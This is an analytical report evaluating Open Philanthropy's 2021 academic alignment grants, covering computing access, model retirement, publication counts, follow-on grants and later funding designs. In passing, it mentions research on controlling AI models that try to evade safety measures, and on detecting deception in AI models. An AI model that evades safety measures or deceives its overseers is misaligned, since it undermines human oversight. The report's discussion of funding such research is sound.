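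However, researchers who want to improve human feedback don't need to train GPT-4 from scratch. OpenAI reports that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. If the same proportion held for GPT-4, that stage would have cost less than $800,000 in computing, not much more than an average grant. The larger obstacle was that universities didn't have the original model.

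University hardware was also limited. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, 85% had no budget for renting computers, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's hardware at 3 out of 5 or lower. Respondents volunteered through social media and personal contacts, so they may not represent academic researchers in general. The recipients may also have had more computing power than the respondents, since the call had encouraged generous computing budgets.

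Even rich universities had far less computing hardware than the largest companies. According to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s, the A100's successor, in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that by 2024 companies were producing nearly 90% of notable AI models, and Epoch AI could not identify any that came from a university.

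Several studies suggest that computing matters less than these figures imply. *Resource Democratization* surveyed more than 500 AI researchers, who worried more about talent and data than about computing, with few differences between universities and companies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that academics and company researchers use similar amounts of hardware, although heavy users worry more about running short. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs in the papers they examined, and no strong link between computing and whether the senior author worked at a university or a company.

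Most AI research, including much company research, apparently needs only modest hardware. But very few groups could have done the company work that went furthest, such as extracting 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Surveys of finished papers also don't count experiments that nobody attempted because the hardware wasn't available.

### Closed models and withdrawn services

More money wouldn't have given outside researchers full access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights secret, so outsiders couldn't trace how it recalled a fact or probe its hidden states. OpenAI's simpler models also became harder to study. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) notes that OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities that GPT-3.5 models assign to individual tokens, which Raffel's test of factual consistency needs. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* listed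 these probabilities among the features still missing from its newer chat service.

Researchers could also lose a model altogether. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex three days later. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and warned that other researchers would no longer be able to check those papers' results. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for access for a limited time.

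Recipients who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service faced the same risk. OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the shutdown of the original service to 4 January 2024, three months before a full two-year grant would have ended. Customers lost access to every model they had trained on it. OpenAI also retired the models that Recchia's group had used to write material for *FindTheFlaws*. It retired the GPT-3.5 version before the paper came out and the GPT-4 version a year afterwards. The dataset is still usable, but nobody can extend it with the same models.

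Model retirement is a common problem in other fields too. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication.

### Strong models that anyone could download

Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the parameters, removed much of this problem. The earliest results from the call concern GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. By 2023 and 2024, the groups led by Durrett, Finn, Hashimoto and Belinkov were using Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Hao and colleagues found that Llama was the most widely used family in papers on large models from 2022 to 2024.

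Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months on tests of hacking ability. If the gap had been this small in April 2022, recipients could have studied nearly the same systems as the companies, although they would still have needed somewhere to run them. The National Deep Inference Fabric now offers a place to run some of the largest open-weight models.

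Companies also have data that outsiders can't download. OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts its customers had submitted. A university group can hire raters, but it can't easily find out what millions of people ask an assistant to do.

### Who publishes safety research?

Universities publish more papers about AI safety than companies, but the companies' papers are cited more. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies with six American universities. They used a language model to help select papers about safety and reliability from 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. This left 795 papers from the universities and 383 from the companies. They credited each institution with citations in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. By this measure, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind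 each had far more safety citations than any of the universities.

The study leaves out OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations, so the true gap is larger. But only seven of the 24 people on the call's latest list work at one of the six universities, and the study's definition of safety includes subjects such as bias that the call didn't cover. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* instead lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of safety articles, and puts Carnegie Mellon first when it counts only highly cited ones. The difference may come partly from papers that companies publish only on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues collected these separately for OpenAI and Anthropic because their main database had no Anthropic papers.

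*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a broader sample, all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, identifying 48 safety papers in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. Of the 2,328 safety papers across all years, 107 had authors from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Even if none of these overlapped, they would make up only about 10% of the total. Conference counts leave out much of what companies publish elsewhere, but they make it hard to argue that companies pushed universities out of the field.

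Companies have concentrated on safety research that also improves their products. RLHF made OpenAI's models more useful to customers, so OpenAI had a reason to pay for it whether or not the company worried about a catastrophe. Strauss and colleagues found that company safety work increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the research on bias. They also counted 53 papers on misinformation from universities and eight from companies.

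Public counts probably understate what companies know. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that it could count only published papers, and that companies may keep results private when publishing them would help competitors.

### Replacement, adoption and joint work

A company can end up ahead of a university project in several ways, and they have different implications for the grant.

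| What happened | Example | Connection to the call |
|---|---|---|
| A company was ahead from the start | Assistants trained with RLHF | None |
| Company models replaced an academic method | Entailer, overtaken by reasoning models | Output of a funded group |
| Companies adopted an academic result | Direct Preference Optimization, GPQA, FActScore | Recipients took part, but no clear credit to the grant |
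| A company and a university worked together | Veitch's method of combining rewards, with Google | The paper credits Open Philanthropy |

A project that a company replaced may have made no lasting difference, whereas adoption means that the company's progress depended partly on academic work. Citations can't reliably distinguish the two, because researchers also cite work they know about but didn't build on. There is better evidence of adoption when a company trains a product with a method, as Meta did with Direct Preference Optimization, or reports scores on a dataset, as many do with GPQA. No published study appears to trace companies' use of the call's results in this way.

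The results that companies adopted were easy to reuse. A company can apply a set of questions, a scoring procedure or a new loss function to a much larger model without giving outsiders access to anything. OpenAI had tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA by January 2022, four months after the test came out. In that case academic and company work were also hard to separate, since Jacob Hilton co-wrote both TruthfulQA and the InstructGPT paper.

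Some recipients helped produce the company work that went beyond the work at their own universities. Grosse and Bowman, for example, both co-wrote research with Anthropic. Researchers disagree about how common such links are. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies they studied and universities. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary study of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, also found that company laboratories were insular, but that a small group of researchers with several affiliations connected them to universities. In AI research more generally, *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) found that academics led most joint papers at two large conferences between 2010 and 2023.

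### Is being overtaken a success?

If Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to start new lines of research, being overtaken could be a good result. In its call, it expressed particular interest in making interpretability work on larger models, which no university could do with $692,000 once the largest models cost tens of millions to train. If a small grant produces an idea and a company develops it at its own expense, the funder gets much more research than it paid for.

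But this argument holds only if the grants influenced the companies, and there is little sign that they did so for the largest advances. OpenAI was already using RLHF. The interpretability brief came from Olah at Anthropic, so the company that later did the most ambitious work had helped set the universities' agenda. Other researchers also arrived independently at some of the recipients' ideas, including function vectors and training a model to imitate best-of-n sampling.

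The growth of the field doesn't settle the question either. The number of safety papers at the three conferences grew fastest in proportional terms between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had made language models popular. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that 120 papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder, but the count covers all of Open Philanthropy's grants. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available were linked to any of the safety organisations or funders it tracked.

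The grants therefore seem more likely to have funded research on RLHF and feature extraction alongside the companies' own than to have started it. The evidence of success is stronger for tests and training methods because companies demonstrably used some of them, but the papers describing the best examples don't clearly credit the call.

Companies did not overtake every project. Their extra computing power would have helped them little in Durrett's study of answer length, which needed only small models, or in the 2023 debate experiment, which needed skilled debaters.

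## What does the record show about paying universities for alignment research?

University grants paid for some useful safety research, but the record doesn't show whether the same money would have achieved more elsewhere. At least half of the people on Open Philanthropy's lists were still working on related subjects in 2024 or later, and at least eight of them, or their groups, received other Open Philanthropy grants. Open Philanthropy had very few staff to follow their progress. Its later calls were designed quite differently, though it doesn't seem to have cited the 2021 call as the reason.

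### What the recipients did next

Good Ventures' list is a poor guide to where the recipients work now. The 20 people on every version are listed with the same institutions in 2025 as in the earliest copy, so the list probably records where they worked when they applied. Monte MacDiarmid clearly moved, since he had no institution on the earliest list and was doing safety research at Anthropic by 2024. Roger Grosse and Samuel Bowman wrote papers with Anthropic, but co-authorship alone doesn't show that a professor has changed jobs.

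Knowing what happened to the people who led the papers, such as Kevin Meng (ROME and MEMIT) and Eric Todd (function vectors), would be at least as useful. If a student learned interpretability on a grant and then joined a safety team, no paper's acknowledgements would record that result of the grant. The same training might have done harm if the student went to a company to make models more capable. No published study appears to have followed these careers into 2026.

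At least 14 of the 28 recipients published work on one of the call's subjects in 2024 or later, or received a grant in that period for such work or for testing dangerous abilities. They are Artzi, Bau, Belinkov, Blei, Bowman, Finn, Hadfield-Menell, Hashimoto, He, Iyyer, Kang, MacDiarmid, Recchia and Veitch. Some of the 2024 papers may have come out of the original grants, which ran until about April of that year. At least five recipients (Bau, Belinkov, Iyyer, Kang and Recchia) published such work or received such a grant in 2025 or later. The true numbers may be higher, since professors publish a lot of work that attracts little attention. These counts don't show that the grants kept anyone in the field, because several of these groups were already working on the same problems in 2021.

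### Who received more money

Although the 2021 grants weren't renewable, Open Philanthropy made other grants to at least eight of the recipients or their groups.

| Recipient | Other support | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| He He | $2,077,350, shared with two other project leaders | Testing how well AI agents carry out cyber operations |
| David Bau | $1,773,217 in three grants | Interpretability |
| Daniel Kang | $1,680,000 in three grants | Hacking benchmarks and a method for auditing models |
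| Tatsunori Hashimoto | $880,000 | Experiment on AI-written research ideas |
| Gabriel Recchia | $408,255 | Sandwiching experiments, datasets and capability tests |
| David Krueger | $140,050 | Collaboration with a nonprofit |
| Samuel Bowman | $40,000 | Dataset and methods for alignment research |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | $30,000 | General work of the research group |

These grants total about $7.0 million, but only Bau's look like a reward for results under the 2021 call. In 2024, Open Philanthropy described the largest of Bau's grants as following its November 2022 grant, which had followed the award under the call.

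More than half of the $7.0 million came through Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls for evidence about what AI agents can do. That includes the New York University project that He helped lead and $800,000 to the University of Illinois Foundation for Kang's hacking tests. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* records another $265,000 for Kang in April 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*, Kang's remaining $615,000 came from a call on AI governance. It pays for research on a cryptographic method that would let an outside tester verify facts about a model without seeing its weights. The funder therefore kept working with some of the same professors while moving them to different problems.

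Three of the smaller grants are harder to interpret. Bowman's grant dates from June 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*. That was only two months after the first awards, so it can't have been a response to results. Open Philanthropy's notices about Recchia and Krueger don't mention earlier support. Recchia's grant could even be the original award under a separate heading, since his name later disappeared from the call's list.

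The money for Bowman, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell all went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups. Open Philanthropy noted that it had also given support in Hadfield-Menell's case in March 2024. Funding a research group through a nonprofit may let the group hire people or buy services without going through its university's administration.

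The largest later award to any recipient's group was probably the $9 million that the government gave Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric. That is more than all the grants in the table combined.

### The people who chose the grants moved on

Open Philanthropy's technical safety team was breaking up as the call opened. In *New roles on my team* (2023), a recruitment post, Cotra recalls that the team had consisted of Nick Beckstead, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey, with Asya Bergal working on it half-time. Beckstead, Olsson and Dewey all left in 2021, before applications closed. Bergal took over the call, while Holden Karnofsky handled larger safety grants. Then Karnofsky moved to other work, and Bergal began working full-time on bringing people into the field.

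Cotra, who had never made a grant before, began making technical grants in November 2022, about a month after the recipients' first progress reports were due. FTX had just collapsed, and hundreds of people had lost, or feared losing, grants its foundation had promised them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra estimated that she made 50 emergency grants in about six weeks, twice as many grants as the 2021 call produced.

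Until October 2023, Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants. The biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each, and the field-building team had eight. Yet by then she had recommended about $25 million in technical grants that year, roughly as much as the funder had recommended in all of 2022. Both totals were considerably higher than in the preceding years, when the team was larger.

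In the same post, Cotra wrote that a well-staffed team would know a good share of the field's most promising researchers, hear about most plausible new projects, have time to consider them, and review what large grants or important groups of grants had achieved. She wrote that her team had "absolutely nowhere near that level of coverage", and that she hadn't had time to get to know academics who could work on safety.

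Nobody has published an evaluation of the 2021 call, probably in large part because of staff shortages. By the time there were results to evaluate, both people who had run the call were doing other jobs. Caution about publishing may also have played a part. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy gave up its early ambition to publish its reasons for turning down grants, and that it became more cautious as AI policy grew more contentious and critics searched its publications for embarrassing material. An unpublished internal evaluation could therefore exist.

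### Judging the researcher or judging the idea

Cotra's interview is the closest thing to an insider's criticism of how the funder chose its academic grants. Before she took over the programme, she had avoided it because most of its decisions between 2015 and 2022 seemed to rest on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She considered this reasonable but unsatisfying, because she wanted to be able to explain why a line of research addressed an important problem, why it might succeed, and what would follow if it did. For example, she wanted a good answer for someone who pointed out that interpretability hadn't had much success in the past four years.

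Cotra's description may not fit the 2021 call, because she wasn't on the team that made the awards and was generalizing about seven years of grants. The call also had detailed briefs, including one she wrote, and required applicants to explain how their projects would reduce risk. Still, the recipients fit her description fairly well. Most were established researchers, and some, such as Wellman, produced good work that had little to do with the brief.

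Cotra also gave the best argument against her own approach. Developing a detailed view of each research area takes months, during which the money goes unspent. The grantmaker will probably still be uncertain afterward and want to spread the money around, so it may be better to rely on advisers and spread it from the start. Cotra replied that the preparation changes which grants a funder makes, because someone who understands an area can help researchers find the most useful version of their idea.

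Cotra tried both approaches. When renewing grants or funding people the funder already knew, she relied on their track record and motives. For new work, she wrote the 2023 call for agent benchmarks, which she described as much narrower and more fully justified than any technical safety call the funder had issued before. She was fairly happy with the results, but accepted that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much across ten areas with the same effort. According to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024), by October 2024 Open Philanthropy had granted $28 million for technical safety that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks.

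Cotra struggled to hire people to help, partly because she hadn't fully worked out the approach she was hiring them for. She thinks she might have got through the benchmark applications faster alone. She took a long break from work in late 2024 and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, now works on risk assessment at METR.

### Too few grantmakers or too few good proposals?

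Peter Favaloro set up a second technical grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy before the 2025 call. Replying to a critic on an online forum, he agreed that for a year or two Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants had depended too much on how many proposals its staff could evaluate, and that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire technical grantmakers. He added that when the staff looked for what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

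For universities, these may be parts of the same problem. A professor who has never worked on alignment is unlikely to have a proposal ready, and may need a detailed call for proposals or several conversations with a grantmaker to write one. Cotra had no time for such conversations in 2023. If she and Favaloro are both right, counting ready proposals would have underestimated what academics could do.

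The funder's later spending supports this, since it committed $351 million in 2025, after hiring more people. But the field had also grown by then, and Open Philanthropy could fund organisations that hadn't existed in 2021. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that the funder had been slow to act on the growing value of technical safety research and was "playing catch-up".

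### Sharing the job with the government

A funder short of grantmakers can let another funder choose the projects. In February 2023, the NSF opened a programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The NSF planned to award $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million for the programme.

The programme's aims overlapped with those of the 2021 call. Its description of unsafe behaviour included systems that competently achieve objectives nobody intended, which is very close to competent misgeneralization. According to the description, researchers might also need to reverse-engineer models to find faults that ordinary tests miss. But all applicants had to define safety precisely for a whole system, describe the conditions in which the system would be safe, and show how they would verify it. Research on defending systems against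 attackers was out of scope.

These rules suit a robot or a power grid better than a chatbot. An engineer can specify that a car must stay a certain distance from pedestrians, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a safe answer to whatever a user might ask.

NSF announced 11 projects that would share $10.9 million, or about $991,000 each. They include a supervisor for household robots and self-driving cars, stress tests for vehicle software, and several studies of reinforcement learning with safety guarantees. Only two clearly concern generative AI: a Harvard project on mathematical guarantees for systems like ChatGPT, and one at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois on programs that generate sequences. None of the 11 summaries mentions interpretability.

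Cooper (2024) dates the announcement to late June 2024, but some projects had begun earlier. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported in December 2023 that the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory had won two of the first awards. One of them has the same title as a project on the 2024 list, so that list probably covers the programme's first round.

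With $5 million, Open Philanthropy helped start a larger government programme that needed little work from Open Philanthropy's staff. Most of the resulting projects aren't about the systems it worries about. They may still be good safety research, since a self-driving car that hits someone is a real failure. But for a funder concerned with AI systems that seek power, the programme is worth less than its total budget suggests.

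### Later designs

FAR.AI received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to regrant to academics and independent researchers. Its page *Grantmaking* lists four projects, at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich. Three of them study attacks on AI systems, a topic the NSF programme excluded. FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts, because it too has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. Regranting moved the staffing problem to another organisation without fully solving it. Nominations also favour people experts already know, whereas Open Philanthropy had hoped its open calls would find people they didn't know.

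| Programme | Eligible applicants | First step | Usual grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 call | Anyone | Proposal of 2 to 5 pages, one deadline | Up to $1 million over up to two years |
| NSF programme, 2023 | US universities and research nonprofits | Proposal of up to 15 pages, two deadlines | Up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four |
| FAR.AI regranting | Researchers nominated by experts | Nomination | Not listed |
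| 2025 call | Anyone | 300 words, at any time before the deadline | $50,000 to $5 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Individuals and institutions worldwide | Proposal | $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years |

The 2025 call made the biggest changes. In 2021 Open Philanthropy had offered one kind of grant, for a single project. In 2025 it was willing to pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new research organisation, including start-up money for professors opening their first laboratory. Applicants sent a 300-word outline. Open Philanthropy aimed to respond within two weeks and hoped to make most decisions within about two months. The 2021 timetable was almost as fast once applications closed, but by February 2022 it was too late to apply.

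The four research directions of 2021 became 21 areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight of them as favourites and said it would set a high bar for three. Some of the requests reflected what researchers had learned since 2021. Open Philanthropy wanted practical uses for interpretability because it knew of few cases where such methods had beaten simpler ones, and it asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders. None of the 21 areas is specifically about truthfulness, although that direction has more names than any other on the latest list for the 2021 call.

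The announcement didn't attribute any of these choices to the 2021 call. It described the new call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, much as the organisers had described the earlier one. Cotra did explain why she made her 2023 call so narrow, but she was reacting to the funder's technical grants in general. Any public explanation from the funder of what it learned from the 2021 call is hard to find, if one exists.

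Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, has kept the $1 million limit in its pilot programme, summarized in *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, which supports research on detecting and reducing deception in AI models. Grantees will also receive software engineering support and credits for commercial models, and can apply to use the funder's computing resources. This support addresses a weakness of the 2021 grants, since a professor with $692,000 could hire students but might have struggled to hire an experienced engineer or get computing time.

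### Independence and open tools

The best argument for paying universities is that they can do work companies have little reason to do or publish. Durrett's study of how much RLHF rewards length is a good example. Coefficient Giving makes a similar argument for philanthropy in general, pointing out that companies often gain little from producing reliable public data on AI progress. Percy Liang's group at Stanford created one of Coefficient Giving's main successes, the hacking benchmark Cybench.

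But nonprofits can also be independent, and most of the other technical successes that Coefficient Giving lists came from them. It credits Epoch AI with the data on AI progress and Redwood Research with pioneering ways to control models that try to evade safety measures. The list includes nothing from the 2021 call. This is weak evidence that the call failed, because Coefficient Giving chose its examples to attract other donors, but it suggests that the funder didn't consider the call's results among its most persuasive.

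Professors are not always independent of companies. Veitch's group did some of its best work with Google, and Grosse's largest study used Anthropic's models. A company that provides a model can decide what an outsider may do with it.

Universities have an advantage over new nonprofits because they already have payrolls, students and other income. Open Philanthropy's staff found that new organisations, especially those with inexperienced founders, often brought complications that academic grants didn't. Many of Open Philanthropy's main grantees also want most of their money to come from elsewhere, and professors are used to combining funders. But combined funding makes it harder for anyone judging the grants to tell what each funder paid for.

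Academic groups also tend to share what they make, such as NNsight, GPQA and VeriScore, which are all useful to others. But public tools need maintenance long after a two-year grant ends, and a professor gets less credit for fixing software than for publishing a new paper. NDIF could take on that work because of its government grant.

### Training and the academic calendar

A grant to a professor usually pays students, who may go on to work in safety for decades. Coefficient Giving thinks that helping people do doctorates or move into safety is one of the most effective ways to increase the number of researchers. This may be the strongest case for the 2021 grants, but nobody can test it without records of the students' careers.

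There are also more direct ways to train people. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. People who apply to MATS already want to work in the field, while a professor may interest a student who had never considered it, so the figure doesn't show that MATS is better than a doctorate. Even so, Cotra thinks if she had graduated in 2022, she would probably have joined MATS and then tried to get a job with a safety group.

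Universities also hire slowly, and the 2021 timetable made this worse. Open Philanthropy planned to announce its decisions in late March 2022, and American doctoral programmes usually expect applicants to accept offers by mid-April. A professor who needed a new student would probably have had to wait until autumn 2023, when a two-year grant would have had about seven months left. Professors could hire postdocs or assign existing students sooner, but existing students often have projects already, so a grant is more likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway.

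Longer grants would help, and the NSF's three- and four-year projects fit a doctorate much better. But a project planned for four years may be out of date before it ends. The start-up packages in the 2025 call are a reasonable compromise, because they pay for a new laboratory without tying it to one experiment.

Coefficient Giving has also continued to make ordinary project grants. In December 2025, the University of Waterloo announced one such grant, worth $412,500 over two years, to make AI agents safer and more reliable (*Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025).

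### Whose questions do professors answer?

Professors choose their own problems, and their students need papers to get jobs. Both can pull a project away from what the funder wanted. A careful study that finds nothing may be valuable to a funder but hard to publish, which is presumably why Steinhardt promised in 2021 that a good search for deception would count as a success even if it found none. Bowman's group did publish two experiments in which debate failed to help, so academic incentives don't always keep negative results from being published.

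Projects can also drift towards making AI more capable. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) made this complaint about benchmark grants to professors who build agents, such as $1,045,620 to Princeton for a software engineering test. The complaint is fair, because developers can use a good benchmark to see what to improve, and companies can adopt one quickly, as they did with GPQA. However, people who build agents may also be the best at testing them.

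A detailed brief keeps research closer to the funder's goals. Cotra's 2023 call described what a good benchmark would look like, and the funder got several that governments now use. The 2021 briefs gave professors much more freedom, so the same programme funded studies of negotiation and the geometry of hidden states. But a narrow call works best when the funder knows what it needs, and in 2021 hardly anyone knew which questions about language models would matter most. Tighter instructions then might only have produced more research on the weaknesses of GPT-J.
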